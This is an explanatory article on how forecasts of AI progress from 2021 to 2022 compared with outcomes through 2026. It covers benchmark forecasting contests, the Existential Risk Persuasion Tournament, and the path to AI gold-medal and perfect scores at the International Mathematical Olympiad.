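# AI milestones that arrived faster than forecast, 2023 to 2026

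## What counts as a forecast that was too slow?

AI forecasting means stating in advance, with a date and usually a probability, what AI systems will be able to do, what they will cost or how widely people will use them. For most of the field's history, such statements were too vague to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, describes the older predictions as largely informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking. From about 2019, funders and research groups began to run tournaments in which people give numerical forecasts and a written rule settles each question once the outcome is known, a step forecasters call resolution.

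Many forecasts of AI progress came due between 2023 and 2026, and the forecasts missed in both directions. Some predicted sweeping changes did not happen on time, while AI systems reached some milestones years before forecasters expected, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. An underprediction is a forecast of less or later progress than occurred, and an overprediction is a forecast of more or earlier progress. Forecasts come in different forms, and a miss looks different in each.

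### Measuring a miss

Some forecasts give the probability of an event by a date, such as a 10% chance that an AI system wins a certain contest before the end of next year. The natural way to judge such a forecast is by the probability it gave to what happened, which is 10% if the system wins and 90% if it does not. The Brier score, a common penalty for these forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the system wins and 0.01 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecast that gave less than 50% to an event that happened was on the slow side, but it need not be a mistake, because events that a good forecaster puts at 10% should happen about one time in ten.

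Other forecasts name a median arrival date, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If the median is 2030 and the event comes in 2025, the forecast was five years too slow. That is a large error if the forecaster expected to wait seven years, but a modest one if they expected to wait thirty.

Median dates can also mislead anyone who collects early arrivals. If an unbiased forecaster gives twenty milestones a median date of 2035, and three of them have happened by 2026, those three are at least nine years early, and none of the other seventeen can count as late yet. A list of resolved cases drawn up in 2026 would therefore contain only milestones that arrived earlier than forecast, even though the forecaster was unbiased. The fair test compares the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by 2026 with the share of milestones that had arrived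 by then.

A third form is the predicted score, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The miss can be measured as the difference between the forecast and the result or as the ratio of one to the other, and the two can give different impressions. For example, a rise from 2% to 6% is only four points but triples the score. Near the top of the scale, a small gain in points can mean a large drop in errors, as when a system goes from 90% to 95% and halves its error rate. If forecasters gave scores for several future years, one can also express the gap in time by finding the year in which they expected the score that systems have already reached.

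All these forms fit on one scale if the forecaster gave a full probability distribution and not only a central guess. The scale is the outcome's percentile, meaning the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the outcome. An outcome at the 50th percentile matched the forecaster's median. An outcome at the 97th percentile means the forecaster gave only a 3% chance to anything higher. Percentiles are comparable only if a higher one always means more progress, so an analyst has to reverse the scale for questions where a lower figure is better, such as error rates or arrival dates.

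### Why one miss proves little

An unbiased forecaster should see outcomes above their median forecast about half the time, so one such outcome is no more surprising than a coin landing heads. On four independent questions, three or more outcomes will be above the median by chance 31% of the time. On ten, eight or more will be above it by chance only about 5% of the time, so bias becomes a better explanation than luck.

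That sum depends heavily on the misses being independent. One new model can raise scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same week, and a forecaster who did not foresee the model will then miss a dozen questions. Those misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve.

A forecaster whose median is exceeded half the time may still give ranges that are too narrow, so that too many results fall outside them on both sides. Forecasts are calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, for instance when nine outcomes in ten fall inside the 90% ranges. If forecasts are well calibrated, the percentiles at which outcomes fall in their forecast distributions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Percentiles bunched near the top suggest underprediction, and percentiles bunched at both ends suggest overconfidence.

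### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

An early, well-documented case is a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH consists of mathematics competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Something Something v2 tests video recognition. The fourth benchmark measures how well systems classify small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset after an adversary has altered them to cause errors. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first year's forecasts with the results.

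| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Gap in points | Result inside the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The direction of the misses is weak evidence, since three out of four results could easily land above the median by chance. The size of the misses is stronger evidence. If the 90% ranges had been sound and the questions independent, two or more of the four results would have fallen outside them about 5% of the time. On MATH, the result was four times the forecast, in the far upper tail of the distribution. The same forecasters had predicted MATH scores of 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so they expected a score of about 50% in the middle of 2025. That score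 came three years early, nine months after the contest closed.

The language model Minerva set its MATH record on the day the forecasting question resolved. The previous best was about 7%, so if the announcement had come a day later, the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high. The large error would then have appeared in the next year's question, where the forecast for June 2023 was 21% and the best score was 69.6%. The contest's forecast for mid-2025 was 52%, but the best score had already reached 94.8% by the start of that year, the figure at which Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved.

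The platform's design may have contributed to the misses, since its interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, and the prizes came to roughly $20 per participant for each question. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit. The June 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who had published his own contest forecasts, commented that even with wider ranges the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile. The pay and the interface therefore do not explain the miss on MATH, but they may explain part of the miss on MMLU, where Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that a less restrictive interface would have brought the result inside his 90% range.

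In 2021, Steinhardt was startled that forecasters predicted a score above 50% on MATH by 2025, and he thought they were too bold. He believed that the typical machine-learning researcher expected even less, but he based this on conversations and had no registered forecasts from such researchers to check it against.

### The second round

In July 2022, two weeks after these results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he slightly overpredicted MATH, where the result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, and slightly underpredicted MMLU, where the result of 86.4% fell at his 66th. Both are what one would expect of a forecaster without much bias.

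Steinhardt ranked the crowd on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, slightly ahead of himself, and Hypermind's forecasters last. Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5% in July, when he publicly called it too low. Its forecasts closed a month after his, but the result again fell far outside their distribution. Between himself and Hypermind he placed the participants of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, with its AI experts ahead of its superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy. The XPT placements were provisional. Its questions concerned 2024 and 2030, so he had to use the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 in place of actual results.

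By then, the Metaculus crowd was overestimating progress on MATH. On the Metaculus question page *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's median for June 2023 is 76.3% and its lower quartile 70.7%, so the result fell in the bottom quarter of its distribution. Some forecasters seem to have learned from 2022 within a year and perhaps overcorrected.

Two questions are little evidence for any ranking, as Steinhardt says, and these two were not independent. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, set the MMLU record, and a version of it with further training on mathematics set the MATH record. Soon after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH for GPT-4 with a tool for running code. Readers of the post disagreed over whether this result should count, since the people who built the dataset had meant it for solvers without calculators. If the question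 had allowed the tool and closed a few weeks later, the crowd's MATH forecast would have been too low instead of too high.

### Who makes the forecasts

Five groups produced most of the forecasts that came due in these years, and each has its own reasons to err. Superforecasters have shown skill mostly on short questions about politics and world events, and many know little about machine learning. People also use the word loosely. Steinhardt called Lifland a superforecaster, and Lifland replied that he did not hold the formal title. Domain experts seldom have any record as forecasters. Sarma and colleagues add that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that wording changes the answers enormously. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of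 labour was 2116. Whether a milestone came early can therefore depend on which wording of the question is used.

Prediction platforms such as Metaculus, Hypermind and Manifold react quickly to news and have a good record on short, well-specified questions. But their questions need checkable criteria, which tends to narrow the target and usually makes it easier to reach. AI-focused volunteers follow the field closely and answer surveys out of interest. The largest such group here is the 421 people who filled in the AI Digest survey about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts beside the results for five benchmarks.

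Company leaders have an advantage in forecasting because they know of models that the public has not seen. They also raise money on the strength of their predictions. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms that invest most are often the ones that make the most aggressive claims about timing, so the spending is weak evidence for the claims. Leaders seldom attach a probability or a resolution rule to their forecasts, so their misses are harder to score than those of other forecasters.

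### Two readings of the period

One interpretation is that underprediction was temporary. Forecasters in 2021 had seen little of what large language models could do, and after the results of 2022 shocked them, they raised their expectations until their forecasts were too high about as often as too low. The second round of Steinhardt's contest partly fits this interpretation, and at least one XPT participant cited the first round as a warning not to underestimate progress again. But Hypermind's forecasters had lived through the same shock and still underpredicted progress on MMLU two years in a row.

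On the other reading, the direction of the error depends on the kind of question. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) examined 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. He took the percentile of each outcome in the Metaculus forecast at the time the question closed and tested whether the percentiles were evenly spread. He found no sign of bias across all the questions together, but when he split them by subject, the forecasters had underpredicted benchmark scores and overpredicted both computing power and the number of research papers. They had also overpredicted economic indicators slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

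Prieto was cautious about the result. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of new papers over six months may follow conference deadlines more than the growth of the field. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Still, the split has a plausible cause. A benchmark score can jump when one laboratory publishes a result, whereas economic figures depend on what many people do.

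The two readings imply different results for forecasts made from 2023 on. If underprediction simply ended, benchmark results should exceed the median forecast about half the time, as should results on everything else. If the direction of the error depends on the kind of question, benchmark results should keep beating the forecasts while measures of adoption and economic effect keep falling short. Steinhardt's contests cannot show which reading is right, because all their forecasts date from 2021 and 2022 and concern benchmarks.

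## How did forecasts made in 2022 compare with AI progress to 2025?

Steinhardt's contests covered only benchmarks, so they cannot show whether forecasters underestimated progress in AI in particular or in technology in general. The XPT, a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows that comparison because the same people forecast AI, climate technology, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. Of the 169 participants, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risk or threats to humanity in general.

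The tournament had 172 questions, with dates from 2024 to 2100, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute analyzed those 38 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025.

### How participants forecast

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams. Later they merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper that draws on the tournament's forecasts, a typical participant spent dozens of hours on the tournament. But one participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), recalled that other people's notes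 often looked hasty and that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive.

An organiser can reward accuracy only after a question resolves, so this approach does not work for questions about 2050 or 2100. For these, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other participants will forecast. It also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. On the 38 near-term questions, it could later compare the forecasts with what happened.

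The expert sample has two weaknesses. It included few AI specialists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), by Hadshar with the institute, counts nine on one question about advanced AI and five on another. The sample was also unusual in its make-up, as about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members take a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader of the institute's announcement added that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues.

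Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, they had at least four months to take into account the results that surprised Steinhardt's forecasters, because the MMLU result came out before the tournament opened and the MATH result came out in its first month.

### Three language benchmarks

Three of the resolved AI questions were about language model benchmarks: MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams) had also appeared in Steinhardt's contests. QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about long passages, and the questions are designed so that readers who only skim the passage will often get them wrong.

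The MMLU record rose to 86.4% within five months of the forecasts closing, and the MATH record had reached 94.8% by the start of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to these results and to an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

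| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The last row is an unweighted average of these four questions and leaves out the other indicators of AI progress among the 38. Without the Olympiad question, the averages would rise to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, even though the merged teams had shared their arguments.

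### What the percentages measure

The institute's summary describes these figures as probabilities assigned "to the achieved outcomes". That phrase could refer to either of two calculations, and the table's meaning depends on which one it refers to.

The forecasters' probabilities can be read as tail probabilities, meaning the chance of a score at least as high as the one that occurred. On this reading, the superforecasters' 9.3% for MATH puts the result at about the 91st percentile of their forecast, and their 7.2% for MMLU puts it at about the 93rd. Both results would be surprising but inside a 90% range, which ends at the 95th percentile. The miss was larger in Steinhardt's first contest, where the MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range. For the experts, the MATH result would be at about the 79th percentile, MMLU at the 75th, and QuALITY just above the median.

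The other calculation is the probability given to a range of scores that contains the result, such as 90% to 95%. This probability depends on the width of the range, so a low figure need not mean a large error. Someone with no idea of the answer would give each of ten equal ranges 10%, so an expert group that gave 43.5% to the correct range would have forecast QuALITY very well. The percentages would also not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, but the institute stated that all three scores were significantly higher than participants had anticipated.

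The experts were close on QuALITY under either calculation, and the superforecasters' errors on MATH and MMLU are clearer evidence that forecasters underpredicted progress.

If the superforecasters' average of 9.7% and the experts' average of 24.6% are tail probabilities, we can estimate how likely such results are to be bad luck. A well-calibrated forecaster's tail probabilities average about 50%. On four independent questions, such a forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand times, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. But the questions were not independent, since better language models raised the scores on all of them. If the four results amount to a single surprise, well-calibrated forecasters would do as badly as the superforecasters about one time in ten, and as badly as the experts about one time in four. The true strength of the evidence lies between these extremes.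 It is fairly strong against the superforecasters and weak against the experts.

### Why participants expected less

Hadshar summarises the teams' written arguments about when advanced AI would arrive. Those who expected a long wait argued that scaling laws, the regular gains that come from training larger models on more data, might stop holding, that developers might run out of training data, and that the last part of the problem might be the hardest. Some pointed to the poor record of past AI forecasts, including those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and to what they saw as an optimistic bias on Metaculus. Those who expected a shorter wait cited impressive recent progress, though others replied that this gave the recent past too much weight. On the benchmarks that resolved, recent progress was the better guide to the results.

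Participants also expected slow growth in training spending and slow improvement in algorithms. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, another post on the tournament, compares their forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch estimated that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 34% to 91% a year, while the XPT superforecasters expected 6% to 11% and the experts from all fields expected 6% to 20%. The superforecasters also expected better algorithms to make a given amount of computing 1.2 to 1.6 times as effective each year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 1.6 to 4.5 times. Epoch's figures are estimates, not outcomes, but the gap helps to explain the benchmark forecasts. Forecasters who expected spending to grow by about 10% a year had little reason to expect the best MATH score to rise from 50% to 95% in about two years.

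After debating, the superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed about when advanced AI would arrive, with final medians of 2060 and 2046 respectively. Over the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates fell by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views on the long-run threats either. The superforecasters' greater agreement was therefore not evidence that their forecasts were becoming more accurate.

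### The climate questions as a comparison

The XPT participants overpredicted progress in climate technology, so general caution about new technology does not by itself explain why they underpredicted progress in AI.

| Measure for 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
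| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters and experts both greatly overpredicted progress on hydrogen and carbon capture. Hydrogen cost two-thirds more than the superforecasters expected and more than twice what the experts expected. The superforecasters' carbon-capture forecasts were too high by a factor of 32, and the experts' by a factor of 60.

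Two questions make a small control group, and their errors may share a cause, as the errors on the AI questions do. Both outcomes depend on companies building expensive plants, so anything that delays construction or raises its cost would throw off both forecasts. The comparison does show that the participants didn't underestimate every technology. It also fits the view that the direction of the error depends on the kind of question, since a carbon-capture plant takes years to finance and build, while benchmark scores can rise suddenly.

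Domain experts may have forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters partly because specialists tend to expect their own field to advance quickly, and not only because of their knowledge of the field. Domain experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, and there it made them less accurate.

Across all 38 questions, the groups' advantages and disadvantages roughly cancelled out, and the gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups was not statistically significant. Superforecasters were therefore no worse than experts overall, although they were worse on the AI benchmarks.

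### Forecasters against simple rules

The institute also compared the participants with an educated sample of the public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles. The errors on AI therefore came from people who were much better than most at forecasting.

Two mechanical rules did better than individual superforecasters and experts. One rule predicted no change, and the other extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

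The rules' success supports starting from the trend, but less strongly for AI than it first appears. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change works for the use of nuclear weapons, but would have failed badly on the MATH benchmark.

Extending a trend would also have been difficult on MATH, because the forecast depended on which trend was used. The trend before Minerva was almost flat, and Minerva then raised the record by more than 40 points in a single day. A forecaster who treated that jump as a normal year's progress would have expected scores near 100% by the end of 2023, while one who treated it as a one-off would have expected little more than 50%. The rule's success on 38 mixed questions does not show which of these a forecaster should have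 chosen.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped to learn from the near-term questions whose views on long-run dangers deserve more trust. The two groups differed widely on these dangers, most of all on AI. The median domain expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. If the more accurate forecasters had mostly been on one side, that would have been some evidence for that side.

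The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The superforecasters' low probabilities for AI progress therefore do not discredit their low estimates of extinction risk, nor does the experts' greater accuracy on AI confirm their higher estimates. A likely reason is that the participants most worried about AI and those least worried had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes could not favour either group by much.

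This result also raises a doubt about reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. In 2023, before any outcomes were known, the institute found that the participants who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. It was testing this skill as an early sign of reliability on long-run questions. So far, the participants whose own forecasts proved more accurate have not tended to give lower estimates of risk.

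The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts gave it 9%.

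## How early did AI reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad?

The XPT participants underpredicted four AI results, and the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) surprised them most. In the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, the superforecasters' median date was about ten years too late and the experts' about five. When the forecasts closed in October 2022, the superforecasters therefore expected the gold medal in roughly thirteen years and the experts in roughly eight, but it took less than three.

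### How the Olympiad awards gold

Each country sends up to six students under 20 to the IMO. On each of two days, they have 4.5 hours to write proofs for three problems. Graders mark each proof from 0 to 7, so a perfect score is 42. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), graders give partial credit sparingly, and a correct answer without a proof earns at most one point. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so Problems 3 and 6 are usually the hard ones.

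The gold cutoff changes from year to year. About half of the contestants receive medals, with gold for roughly the top 8%, and a jury chooses the exact cutoffs. *IMO medal boundaries* shows that the jury has not always used the same formula. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Results* give gold cutoffs of 32 points for 2023, 29 for 2024 and 35 for 2025, while Manifold's *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* lists a cutoff of only 24 for 2021. Four perfect solutions, worth 28 points, would have won gold in 2021 but silver in the other three years.

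### One point short in 2024

Google DeepMind scored 28 points on the 2024 problems with two specialised systems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, by Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), notes that this was one point below the gold cutoff. AlphaProof solved three problems by writing proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. The systems worked under easier conditions than the students did. Experts first translated the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

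AlphaProof's best result was Problem 6, which almost no student solved. Epoch AI found the proof unimpressive. AlphaProof repeatedly applied the given condition in a long case-by-case analysis, whereas a human would prove general properties of the function in the problem and build on them. Problems 3 and 5, which it missed, were in combinatorics, where solutions tend to need an original idea. A gold medal in 2025 therefore seemed to depend on whether that year's problems suited this kind of system.

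### Gold-level scores in 2025

On 19 July 2025, three days after the second exam, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 points by solving five of the six problems. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei on the conditions: the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI did not take part in the organisers' process for AI companies. According to The Sizzle, a technology newsletter, three former IMO medallists chosen by OpenAI graded the proofs.

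Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later, with a version of its Gemini Deep Think model that also worked in ordinary language and within the time limit. The IMO coordinators who mark the students' scripts had graded its proofs, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the gold-level score. Both companies' models failed on Problem 6. The gold cutoff that year was 35, so losing one point on any of the other five problems would have meant silver.

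### Full marks in 2026

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai. A gold medal required 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and seven of the 666 students scored 42. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote) then said that their systems, Celia and dots-note-3.0, had also scored 42. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded its solutions and that the rules prohibited human help.

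These claims come from the companies' own statements. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that neither company published enough for outsiders to compare computing resources or the number of attempts. Deedy Das, an investor, reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. But Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that his graders were AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude.

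AI graders can be too generous. Moshkov and colleagues officially entered the 2026 contest with versions of Nemotron, NVIDIA's open-weight model, and IMO graders gave the entry 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. The team's AI verifier and a separate panel of AI judges had both put the score at about 32 because they gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each from the official graders.

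Two other tests used stricter rules. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave a proof seven points if it was complete and none otherwise, and three former medallists reviewed the AI graders' audits. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, solved all six problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of full marks when run in OpenAI's own coding agent. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports six out of six on formal versions of the problems with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3. Even without the companies' announcements, these results make it likely that AI systems could solve the whole 2026 paper.

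### The bet of 2022

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, discussed the Olympiad with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano published their probabilities in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%.

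They also agreed on how much credit each would earn from the outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, because he had given the event twice Christiano's probability and log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Yudkowsky won the comparison, though he had also called the medal unlikely.

Christiano at first thought gold was well over five years away. Within a week he raised his estimate of the chances, after looking up past problems and medal cutoffs and without any news about AI. He later commented on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the bet, that this was a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, as he had been at the IMO in 2008. He added that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

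His 8% was based on a scenario in which a theorem prover solved the more mechanical problems in a year when the cutoff was 28 or lower. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. The 2024 result came close to his scenario. But in 2025 language models won gold with the cutoff at 35, so a low cutoff cannot explain that result.

His forecast on a harder question held up better. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the "hardest problem" in any of those years, normally Problem 6, but Problem 3 if Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. This exception applied in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 did not count, and in 2025 the gold-level systems did not solve Problem 6.

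Some readers thought even 16% was too low. One was a former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a comparable contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics. He argued that existing software could solve most Olympiad geometry problems, and he put the chance of AI solving the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024 at more than 50%. He thought gold would then require solving only one or two more problems of medium difficulty.

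### From 2% to 80%, and back to 45%

The Manifold market on the bet provides a later series of forecasts. Manifold's users trade in play money, and a share's price can be read as a probability. The spring prices come from listings beside Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO*, and the last column shows each forecast's Brier score when AI reached gold.

| Forecaster | Date | Probability of AI gold | Brier score |
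|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| XPT domain experts | October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Manifold | Mid-April 2025 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Manifold | Late May 2025 | 69% | 0.10 |
| Manifold | Early June 2025 | 58% | 0.18 |
| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |

The error shrank sharply between 2022 and April 2025, then grew again. Three days before the exam, the market's forecast was slightly worse than a coin toss, which would have scored 0.25. In a second market, which covered only the 2025 contest, the probability of gold fell from 68% in April to 45% in early June.

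Part of the fall in price may reflect the market's rules rather than doubts about the technology, since the market would resolve to yes only if Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders may also have lost confidence because language models had a poor record on written proofs. On the 2025 American olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO, the best general-purpose models could solve only two of the six problems, according to Epoch AI.

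In a forecast published shortly before the contest, Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result, mostly because the problems might happen to suit it. It expected much less of language models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems and only a 5% chance that one would either show real creativity or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6. Within two weeks, language models from two companies had solved Problem 3.

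A forecaster who followed the field closely was still surprised in the final month, though more by the kind of system that succeeded than by the medal itself. According to a comment on Christiano's post, the market moved to 93% after OpenAI's announcement.

Forecasts for the next contest were closer. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was about 80% confident AI could solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO by the end of that year. The strict tests of 2026 suggest that AI could do so within about three months of the exam.

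### Did the 2025 scores deserve the name of gold?

The first objection is that OpenAI arranged its own grading, outside the contest. Christiano's rules for the bet, set in advance, allowed a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and gave no partial credit. The objection also matters less because of Google DeepMind's result. Without OpenAI's score, the milestone would have come only two days later.

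Some people at the contest doubted that Google's grading was official in the usual sense. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes and discussions with team leaders and other coordinators. No formal rules governed AI entries that year. A blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". But Dolinar confirmed Google's score by name, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in a statement reproduced by Willison that IMO coordinators had graded and certified the result.

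The doubts have some force because the cutoff was 35, so a stricter grader needed to find only one flaw to put the result below gold. But even if the milestone moves to July 2026, when IMO graders marked NVIDIA's proofs, the early forecasts were still too late, by about nine years for the superforecasters' median and about four for the experts'.

The second objection is about computing power. Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of computing the companies used, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*. The article also objects that a system may write many solutions and submit the best, as if several students had worked separately and then handed in one paper. According to NVIDIA's disclosures for 2026, its system wrote 384 proofs for each problem in the first round, had AI verifiers judge each proof 16 times, and revised the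 best in later rounds. The whole run used about 4,800 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips.

This is a strong objection to comparing the systems with students, but it does not affect the bet. Christiano's rules let a system generate any number of candidate solutions as long as it chose one itself within the time limit. They barred a company from making many separate attempts and reporting only the successful one, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had followed that rule in 2025.

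### Questions that asked for open models

Christiano and Yudkowsky had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for formal proofs and for a system open to the public before the first day of the contest. Neither of the 2025 results met those conditions. In 2021, Yudkowsky had called the public-access condition a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and wanted credit if the technical capability existed by the end of 2025. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* borrowed Metaculus's conditions but dropped the open-source requirement.

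Requiring the AI to be open-source made a difference of about a year. In October 2024, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, which opened in March 2021, was July 2026, with a 50% chance of a date between March 2025 and October 2028. On 4 July 2025 the median was 21 June 2026. After OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their results, it moved to 15 August 2026, probably because no qualifying AI had won gold at the 2025 contest. NVIDIA's open-weight entry reached the gold cutoff in July 2026, very close to the forecasts. However, NVIDIA released the model's two specialised versions with its report, so a rule requiring release before the contest might exclude them.

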